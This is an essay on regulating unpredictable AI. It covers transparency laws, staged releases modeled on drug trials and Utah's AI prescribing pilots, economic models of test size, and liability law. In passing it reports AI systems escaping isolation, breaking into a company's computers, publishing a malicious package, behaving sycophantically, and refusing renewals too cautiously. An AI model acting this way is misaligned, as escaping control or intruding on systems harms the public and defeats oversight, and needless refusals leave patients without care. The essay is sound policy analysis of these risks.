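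All three laws cover only catastrophic risks that are "foreseeable and material", but they also name the kinds of events they cover, such as a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A developer would therefore have trouble arguing that such an event was unforeseeable, although it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen how it came about. The definition of catastrophic risk also requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so it more clearly leaves out harm that builds up through many small incidents, such as flattery that makes millions of users slightly worse off.

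The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets similar duties for companies that choose to sign it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They must assess four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and look for others, so the Code depends less on what its drafters foresaw. They also describe how they intend each model to behave, which gives outsiders something to compare its actual behavior with.

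### What a regulator can check

Under these rules, an official can check whether a company has published a framework that covers the required topics. If she can see the company's records, she can also check whether it ran the tests it promised, but not whether those tests would have revealed a danger nobody had thought of.

SB 53 also sets no maximum level of risk, so a company can comply more easily by promising little than by making a precise, demanding promise that it could be fined for breaking. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to have these duties, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

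Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, although they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. An audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But an auditor who checked only whether Boeing had followed its procedures might have passed MCAS, so the audits' value depends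 largely on whether auditors also question a company's assumptions.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the basic approach of these laws in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that companies should design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and that governments should be able to verify that evidence. They see SB 53 partly as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. They accept that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and decide how detailed the frameworks must be.

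*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the usually pro-market think tank AEI, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Both reports make a good case against writing detailed safeguards into law, but they do not show that publishing a framework is enough. A published framework protects people only if somebody can discover that the company has broken it or that it was inadequate from the start.

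### Europe's missing standards

The EU planned more detailed rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The AI Act sets general requirements, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn them into technical standards. A developer who follows a finished standard can presume that its system complies with the Act. The committee writing the standards missed its original 2025 deadline.

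In *Inside the Black Box* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2025), Professor Moore, who represents European trade unions on that committee, blames part of the difficulty on unpredictability. The Act requires developers to consider a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but what people can do with it also depends on functions that nobody programmed. Moore also shares Howell's doubt about risk management, because the Act defines risk partly by the probability of harm, which nobody can calculate for an unknown hazard. Even after an accident, an observer may be unable to tell whether somebody misused the system or it had changed by itself.

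Without the standards, companies would have had no agreed way to show that they had met the high-risk duties, so the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has given them more time. Duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring, originally due to begin in August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover have moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The delay shows how long detailed standards can take to write, but it is not a reason to postpone simpler limits, such as a cap on an agent's spending, which a company can set before a committee agrees on how accurate the agent must be.

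### Box-ticking, lost usefulness and outgrown limits

Reed and colleagues argue that the AI Act's detailed procedures encourage box-ticking. A regulator can confirm that a company tested its system, kept records and appointed a supervisor without judging whether any of this made the system safer. Looser duties can lead to the same result. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reviewed the first risk assessments under the UK's Online Safety Act and found that many platforms had left out important information about how they managed risk or not made clear who was responsible for the assessment.

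Companies may also prefer not to know about their systems' faults, because close monitoring produces evidence that others can use against them, and a company that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by requiring monitoring and punishing companies more severely for failing to monitor than for honestly reporting a fault.

Strict limits can also make AI less useful, and Coglianese and Crum worry that rigid barriers would prevent valuable uses that nobody has thought of yet. This is a good objection to writing a figure like $5,000 into a statute, since it would be far too low for a bank and too high for some small shops. The objection is weaker against a law that requires each company to calculate the most harm its agent could do in one action and in one day, have something other than the agent enforce a limit, and show that the limit works. The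 company could choose the figure, and the regulator could challenge it. Like the leash in Coglianese and Crum's metaphor, such a limit would restrict the harm an agent can do, however it behaves.

A limit that was once adequate can also stop working as a general-purpose system becomes more capable. Letting a model read a company's software but not change it may be harmless until a new version of the model can find security holes in the code. Isolation also fails if the model can break out, as OpenAI's models did in 2026. Legal thresholds have the same weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could produce riskier models that stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were already below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. SB 53 therefore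 requires state officials to review its definitions every year.

The company with the payments agent has to review its limits more often than that, because its largest possible loss can change whenever it gives the agent a new tool. If it gave the agent a credit card with a $20,000 limit, the most it could lose in a day would rise from $5,000 to $25,000, even if the model and its error rate on old invoices stayed the same.

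## Releasing in stages

The company with the payments agent can also limit whom the agent deals with. It might let the agent pay three suppliers in the first month, check every payment, and add the rest only if the payments were correct. A fault that nobody foresaw would then affect three suppliers instead of three hundred. Staged release similarly limits how many members of the public a product can hurt while the regulator knows least about it.

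A staged release works only if the harm becomes visible during one stage and somebody can stop the next. That depends on who uses the product first, how many people use it and for how long, what the developer measures, what would stop the release, and who decides. Drug regulators have been making these choices for decades.

### What drug regulators learned

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally tests it on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, who start on low doses so researchers can learn what the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients who have the disease. Phase 3 lasts one to four years and typically compares 300 to 3,000 patients with others who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The Food and Drug Administration estimates that about 70% of drugs get past Phase 1, a third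 of those get past Phase 2, and a quarter or slightly more of those that remain get past Phase 3. About 6% get through all three, so most drugs that turn out to be useless or dangerous never reach the public.

Starting with a few people is not enough if they are all exposed at about the same time. In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. Relative to body weight, the dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. The researchers treated the men about ten minutes apart, but the reaction took about an hour to appear. All six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Later research suggested that the monkeys had been a poor guide because some of their immune cells lack the protein that the antibody activates in people.

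If the researchers had treated one man and waited a day, they would have injured one person instead of six, even with no better understanding of the drug. A British government inquiry recommended waiting between volunteers, and under the European Medicines Agency's 2007 guideline on first trials in humans, researchers should leave enough time between the first volunteers to notice a reaction. For high-risk drugs, the guideline also favors starting with the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of a fraction of the dose animals tolerate.

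Staggering doses helps only if someone acts on the first warning. In January 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, went to hospital one evening after his fifth daily dose of an experimental drug. The next morning, staff gave the other five members of his group another dose. The man died a week later, and several of the others also fell ill. More than 80 people had already taken the drug, mostly in smaller amounts, without serious harm.

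### Six choices in an AI pilot

Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, applies a similar plan to AI. Nolla Health's app asks patients about their medical history, scans their faces and can prescribe topical acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the app prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app refers to a human.

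| Choice | Drug trials | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes first | Usually healthy adults | Adults with mild or moderate acne |
| How many | Up to 100, then several hundred, then up to about 3,000 | 100, then up to 500, then more |
| How long | From months to several years | At least four weeks, then at least eight, within a 12-month agreement |
| What is measured | Side effects, then whether patients do better than a comparison group | Agreement with doctors, and serious side effects |
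| What stops it | Limits that researchers write down in advance, or the regulator's order | Less than 95% agreement, or one serious side effect |
| Who decides | The regulator and an ethics committee, often with an independent monitoring board | The state, in writing |

The best early users are people who would suffer little if the product failed and would notice and report the failure. Patients with mild acne meet the first condition well. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The pilot will therefore show little about how the app would handle those cases, and admitting such patients later would need its own staged release.

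Agreement with doctors is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether patients' skin improves. The agreement rate also depends on how the developer counts. An earlier Utah pilot, run with the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

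The acne pilot's target of 95% lies between those two figures. Doctronic would have missed it by the first count and met it by the second, with the same patients and the same AI. Asking a second doctor only about disagreements can raise the score but never lower it, so a regulator should choose the counting method before seeing any results. She might also ask doctors to write their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's, because they may otherwise defer to it.

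Doctronic's doctors also thought that 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were too cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the 91% figure would then apply to an older version of the product. After such a change, the developer should go back at least one stage.

The main advantage of a rule that stops the release after one serious side effect is that it leaves little room for dispute. But if one patient in 1,000 would have gone to hospital during the pilot anyway, there is a 39% chance of at least one such case among 500 patients. If a case occurs, someone has to judge whether the treatment caused it. As the Rennes trial showed, it is safer to pause before investigating, and a company that profits from continuing should not make the judgment alone.

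Utah's approval is a real check, but the state can agree to loosen the safety protocol partway through. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the protocol, but allows the parties to amend it if all of them sign. Nothing suggests that anyone intends to weaken it.

Doctors have also objected to how the state made its decisions. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules. The state did not suspend the pilot, but has since set up a joint working group with the board and begun an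 independent review of Doctronic's results, which had come from the company's own doctors.

### What 500 patients can show

If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of such harm. The bound falls to about 0.6% if none of the first 500 is seriously harmed.

Even these figures are slightly too favorable to the app. Two doctors approved every prescription for the first 100 patients, so good results for those patients reflect the doctors' checks as well as the app. Only the other 400 received prescriptions that no doctor had checked beforehand, and 400 patients without harm give a bound of 0.75%.

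The target of 95% agreement is also easier to meet than it looks. If doctors would reject 8% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app would still have an 18% chance of meeting the target in its first 100 cases.

A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the state would have to follow about 30,000 patients. At 1,000 new patients a month, that would take two and a half years, longer than the whole pilot. Even in a large Phase 3 drug trial, with 3,000 patients, the chance of seeing such a harm is only about 26%.

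Monthly samples can also miss rare mistakes. Suppose the app treats 1,000 patients a month and in one case in 1,000 makes a serious error that a doctor would recognise but a patient would not report. A 10% sample would include such an error about once every ten months. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticises staged pilots partly because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Reviewing every case would be too expensive for a large service and would remove much of the reason for using AI. But the state could sample more heavily where a mistake would be worst, for example among patients who take several other medicines.

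The early stages are therefore best at revealing frequent failures before they reach many people. That may be enough for an acne cream, because a fault they miss would probably do little damage before somebody noticed it. It would not be enough for a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000.

### Why a limit on users can work better than a tax

The government could charge developers for the harm they cause and let them decide how carefully to proceed, instead of controlling the size of a release itself. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why this can fail when developers and the public disagree about the risk.

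Suppose a product would earn its developer $50 million but might do $1 billion of damage. The public thinks the chance of that damage is 10%, so it expects $100 million of damage and would rather keep the product off the market. The developer thinks the chance is 1%. Even if the law would make it pay for all the damage, it expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases the product. It does this because it sincerely believes it will probably never have to pay, not because it is trying to evade liability.

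The government could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the harm the public expects. In the model, such a tax can stop a harmful product after a test, but it cannot reliably produce a test of the right size, because developers respond differently to the same tax depending on how optimistic they are, and the government can't see how optimistic each one is. If the government adjusted the tax to developers' stated beliefs, they would exaggerate their worries to pay less.

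A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. In the first period, the regulator either lets the developer release the product to everyone or restricts it to a test. In the second period, she looks at the test results and either approves the product for everyone or makes the developer withdraw it. The same limit constrains every developer that wants a wider release, however optimistic the developer is, so the regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes.

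The best size for the test balances the value of information against the harm to the testers. Let N be the number of possible users and κ the number of testers who would be certain to reveal the harm. A smaller test of μ people reveals it with probability (μ/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Finally, let Λ be the expected future gain per user from having the information, divided by the expected loss per tester now. For any test smaller than κ, the best size is

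μ = κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)).

Suppose a product has a million possible users, a test on 100,000 would be conclusive, α is ½ and Λ is 0.05. The best test then has 6,250 people and a 25% chance of revealing the harm. A more optimistic developer might put Λ at 0.1 and want 25,000 testers. If it were optimistic enough, it would skip the test and release the product to everyone. No regulator knows α or κ for a new AI model, so the formula is more useful for seeing what matters than for choosing the size of a test.

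Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the two-stage rule gives the best possible result, but only under several assumptions:

- The regulator's beliefs are the standard by which the model judges the outcome. If she is too pessimistic, the rule faithfully carries out her mistake.
- Developers are never more pessimistic than the public.
- The harm is proportional to the number of users, and everyone can see the results of the test.
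- The regulator can reverse the first release. If she can't, the best rule in the model is simply to approve or forbid the product at the start.

They also compare the rule only with simple taxes that rise in step with the number of users. A tax that took all the revenue from going over the limit would work equally well, but it would in effect be a limit.

Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024) describes an earlier draft that instead favored testing combined with limited liability for harm, and warned that requiring tests of every small change would create needless red tape. According to the newer version, charges for harm still work well when developers know much more than regulators, largely agree with them about the risk and can afford to pay. The case for staged release is therefore strongest where the two sides disagree widely about the risk, as they do with frontier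 AI.

### When the regulator cannot tell what the developer has learned

The model above assumes that test results are public. In practice, a developer often learns things it keeps private, and the regulator may not know how quickly the developer learns or whether the danger can be discovered. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across everything the developer might learn. Their answer is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as the developer expands, and a hard limit on expansion, which could apply to the number of users or the computing power used in training.

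Below the limit, the developer should remain free to react to bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information, so if the developer is worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. An extra charge for each expansion could make the developer stop when continuing would have been better for everyone.

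The limit protects the public against what they call "weak optimism". Suppose that the next expansion is worth 10 to both the developer and society but could do harm of 100, of which the developer would bear 20. The developer goes ahead if it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, while society should go ahead only if the chance is below 10%. A year without an accident might lower the developer's estimate from 60% to 30%, which is enough to persuade the developer but still too high for society. The problem is most likely to arise when the harm would be rare and sudden, because each year without an accident makes the developer a little more confident.

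A fixed limit will sometimes hold back a product that the developer knows is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this because the regulator cannot tell from a developer's eagerness whether its confidence is well founded. They show that a regulator who can gather her own evidence should move the limit, but only in response to that evidence. A regulator without staff who can assess that evidence must either keep the limit fixed or take the developer's word.

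These results also assume that the regulator and the developer start with the same beliefs, that the regulator can measure and enforce the scale of the work, and that she cannot count on making the developer pay for the full harm later. Planning for the worst case is very cautious, and a regulator with good reason to think that the developer learns quickly could do better with a less rigid rule.

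### How AI developers have staged their releases

OpenAI made an early attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, others had trained similar models.

OpenAI released a more capable version of GPT-2 at each stage. It could not gradually admit more users instead, because anyone could download each version and OpenAI could not take it back. The stages were useful only to the extent that people's behavior with a small model predicted what they would do with a large one. OpenAI could not be sure in February 2019 that GPT-2 was as harmless as it now looks, and the nine-month delay had few drawbacks.

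Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented their model, people often found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about the risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic did something close to this with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. By November, it was offering one underlying model in two forms, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

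This is a sensible way to separate uses as well as users, because the public gets most of the benefit without the most dangerous abilities. However, the company itself decided who got access first and when to expand it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their plans, but not to get a regulator's permission before moving to the next stage. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer voluntarily runs a test only if it expects to bear enough of the harm itself, and even then it exposes more people than the public would want. One company's caution is therefore weak evidence that its competitors will also be careful.

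In California, regulators control the staged release of self-driving cars. The state issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel, and offering the cars to the public. It can limit a permit to certain roads, speeds and weather, and can take permits away, as it did from Cruise in 2023. Road tests cannot prove in advance that the cars are safe enough, but the permits let officials see how often the cars stop dead in traffic or confuse emergency crews while only a few hundred are on the road.

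### What sandboxes have achieved

Many governments run staged releases through a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015 for financial products. More than 50 regulators have since copied it, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

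The best evidence on sandboxes is about fundraising. Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox than similar companies that had not entered. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. Investors may have taken admission as a sign of quality, or worried less about trouble with the regulator. The extra capital helps small companies, but it doesn't show whether customers were any safer.

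Evidence on safety is much thinner. In 2017, the British regulator reported that about 90% of the firms that completed a test in its first group were moving towards a wider launch. This may be because it chose good firms and helped them fix their faults, or because the tests were too easy. To find out, researchers would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of sandbox firms and customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. Both economic models above support something like a sandbox, but they assume a regulator who limits the product and acts on what she learns, so they are not evidence that real sandboxes work this way.

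### Harms that stages miss

Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable stage would last. If the acne app prescribed too many antibiotic creams, it would help resistant bacteria spread over months or years, which a four-week or eight-week stage would not show. An injury to an unborn child, like those from thalidomide, might not be discovered until months after the prescription. Longer stages help, but they also delay the benefits, and they may outlast the AI models being tested, since developers replace a model within months.

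Other harms appear only when most people use the same product. Suppose a hiring model rejects people who have changed careers, for no good reason. If one employer in a hundred uses it, these applicants lose one chance in a hundred and will probably never know, but if every employer uses it, nobody will hire them. A trial with 1% of employers would reveal this only if the researchers looked for the pattern and worked out its effect at full scale. Because such harm can grow faster than the number of users, a regulator might sensibly cap a model's market share even after the model has passed every stage.

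Early users may also differ from later ones. People who sign up for a new prescribing app are probably more comfortable with technology than the average patient, and more likely to describe their symptoms clearly. The organisations that Anthropic approves for its less restricted models have reputations to protect. They don't include criminals, and any criminals who did get access early would have a reason to behave until they found something worth stealing. A regulator can make the early patients more representative by recruiting them at random or making sure that they include older and sicker people. She also needs paid testers to attack the product as criminals might.

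Releasing in stages loses most of its value when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can first offer the model through its own computers, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights later. That is better than publishing immediately, but people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, so good behavior on the developer's computers is only partial evidence of what will follow. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, which leaves the choice to approve or forbid that Guerreiro and colleagues describe for such cases. Their result fits weights better than it fits technologies that lock in only their early users. A small first stage can still protect everyone who has not yet adopted such a technology, as in Gans's example, whereas a single published copy of a model can reach anyone.

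### Risks before any release

Rules that apply only once a model is sold come too late for some AI models. Developers use new models internally before selling them, often to write code or help with research, and these models may have fewer safeguards at that stage. One of the models that broke into a real company's computers during Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises was an internal research model. Someone could also steal a dangerous model before its release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, therefore argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

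In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that regulation start before a model exists. Companies would notify the government of any training run above a certain amount of computing power, and later they would also have to submit a risk assessment. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the largest runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A separate "release gate" would let the regulator refuse to authorise a finished model, or demand more tests and safeguards, if independent tests did not show that it was acceptably safe.

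One weakness of approval before training is that nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Belfield himself points out that people often discover a model's abilities only after training it or even releasing it. If a regulator had to approve a training run based on the model's predicted abilities, she would again be relying on a forecast. She can more easily check whether the company protects the weights from theft and whether it will pause training to test the model.

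Internal use can also happen in stages. A developer might first let a few researchers use a new model on computers with no internet connection, then let it write code that somebody reviews, and only later let thousands of copies work on the company's systems. California's law already requires large developers to review their safeguards before they use a model extensively themselves, but it lets them decide what evidence is enough. An outside regulator would find these stages hard to supervise, because internal use has no launch date and no customers to complain. She would need either access to the company's records or employees who can safely report skipped stages.

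## Making developers pay for unforeseen harm

A person injured by an AI system can sue the developer even if no regulator ever examined the system. Liability looks well suited to unpredictable technology because a court acts after the harm, when it has to find out what happened rather than predict what a model will do. Liability should also give developers who expect to pay for harm a reason to test more carefully or delay a release. For harm that nobody foresaw, liability works only if the law makes the developer pay and the developer has the money.

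### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when the threat of lawsuits controls a risk better than rules set in advance. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It is also usually cheaper to run, since courts deal only with cases where harm occurred, while a regulator has to check careful companies too. Rules have the advantage when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue, for example because each lost very little or nobody can tell who was responsible.

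Shavell's point about knowledge applies to AI even though developers are often surprised, because it depends on whether developers know more than regulators. A developer can run a new test on its own model far more easily than an official can. Liability therefore suits a case in which an AI agent deletes a family's photographs. The family notices the loss and knows whose agent did it, and the developer can afford to pay. Liability is much less suited to controlling the risk that a model will help somebody start an epidemic.

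### When ignorance pays

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault that would do $50 million of harm. The developer could spend $1 million on an investigation that would find the fault if it exists, and repairing it would then cost $5 million.

Under strict liability, a developer that doesn't investigate pays an average of $5 million for harm (0.1 × $50 million). Investigating costs an average of $1.5 million ($1 million + 0.1 × $5 million), so it saves the developer $3.5 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if the court accepts that it could not have foreseen the fault, so investigating would still cost $1.5 million on average but save nothing.

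Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Strict liability gives a company the right incentive to investigate, because the company pays for all the harm that an investigation could prevent. Negligence can work as well, but only if courts also blame companies for failing to investigate when they should have. A judge then has to decide what research would have been worth doing and what it would have found.

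Courts sometimes demand more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards for AI could already count in court as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

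Liability also depends heavily on how precisely a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh took a paraffin lamp to an unguarded manhole, and the lamp fell in and exploded, burning him. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the employer of the workmen who had left the lamps liable, because it was foreseeable that a child would get burned. In one of Anthropic's incidents in 2026, a model published a malicious software package because it took the internet for a simulation. The incident looks unforeseeable when described in that detail, but any developer that tests models on hacking could foresee an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computer, which is a broader description of the same event. An AI developer can't easily tell in advance which description a judge will choose.

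Developers have little incentive to investigate harmful AI behavior, and ordinary people cannot predict it, partly because training on human approval teaches models to sound reasonable whether or not they are right. Rane calls this combination the foreseeability paradox and proposes that regulators and courts adopt presumptions that hold until someone rebuts them. Regulators would presume that users will mistake AI for something that thinks like a person, and that developers won't test and share results without an incentive. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than people, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously hurt someone.

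A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, with data and code that others can check. It could also show that independent evaluators tested the model on a representative sample of real uses, and that someone reviews each new use. The developer in the example above would then have a reason to spend the $1 million.

The proposal rewards testing better than it defines how much testing is enough. Since nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, a strict court might never accept a rebuttal, while a lenient one might accept a long report that missed the fault. Rane also writes that the main developers publish no such tests. This is too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed studies of their models' failures, although they choose what to publish.

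### Unknowable dangers in American courts

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos-related diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to allow this defense. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that scientific knowledge about a product depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research. The court also wanted to spare juries a confusing argument about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

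Two years later, the same court largely retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had permanently discolored a child's teeth. The court ruled that a drug company has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and it limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. However, it made the company prove that the information had not been available. Most American states now excuse a maker that failed to warn of an unforeseeable danger.

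The usual argument for *Feldman* is that nobody can warn of an unknown danger, so liability for it only changes who bears the loss. That is true of the warning itself, but less true of a company's earlier decisions, such as how much research to do and how many people to expose at first. The court's compromise on the burden of proof keeps some of the incentive to make those decisions carefully, because a company that never looked for a danger will have trouble proving that there was nothing to find.

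Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the AI did.

The best-known American verdict so far involved a much more predictable failure. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road.

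Before the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. But according to Fortune (2025), she let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, because a jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life". In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

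Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July three states asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, about $128 million. They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the verdict vacated, lists the appeal as pending.

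Rane sees the verdict as part of an emerging pattern in which juries reject attempts to blame the user. But one verdict under appeal is weak evidence of a pattern, and California juries had sided with Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023. *Benavides* also shows little about unforeseeable behavior, because people have known for decades that drivers stop paying attention when a machine does most of the driving. The case is more useful as an example of how much a victim may need the defendant's data. Electrek reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs certain crash data did not exist, an independent researcher then recovered it, and the judge penalized the company for "willful" violations.

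### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, but a victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

A maker can still avoid liability through the development-risk defense if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defense in the old law strictly. It held makers to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not to what the company knew or what its competitors usually did. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, an adviser to the court cited research published only in Chinese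 in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European company could not be expected to find.

OpenAI would have had trouble using this defense for ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025, because researchers already knew how to test models for sycophancy. A developer whose model gave malicious advice about marriage after being trained on insecure code in 2024 would have had a better case.

Courts have disagreed about whether the defense covers a danger that is known in general but cannot be detected in the particular product. In 2001, an English court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could show which. The judge rejected the defense because the risk was known. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted it in a case about blood with HIV that tests could not detect. AI developers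 are often in a similar position, because they know that their models occasionally do something harmful and unexpected, but not what or when. They will rarely be able to use the defense if courts follow the English ruling, though they may use it often under the Dutch one.

The directive is clearer about products that change after their sale. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm caused by that behavior. Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after the sale, but an AI developer cannot use this defense if the defect comes from software it still controls, from an update, or from its failure to supply a safety update. This largely answers Scherer's worry that a court might treat a system's later learning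 as an intervening event that frees the manufacturer from liability.

The development-risk defense also depends on what people could discover while the maker still controlled the product. Suppose nobody could have found a fault in a chatbot when it was released in January, but users' complaints made the fault discoverable in March. If the developer could have updated the chatbot then, it will have difficulty using the defense for an injury in June. Developers therefore have a reason to keep looking for faults after release.

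Victims also get help with proof. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, a victim can also have it presumed by showing that it is likely, though the developer may try to rebut that presumption.

Countries can remove the development-risk defense. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers who follow the directive, report that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A country that wants to introduce a new exclusion of the defense must confine it to specific kinds of product and justify it in the public interest. A legislature could therefore make AI developers liable for undiscoverable defects without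 changing the rule for other products.

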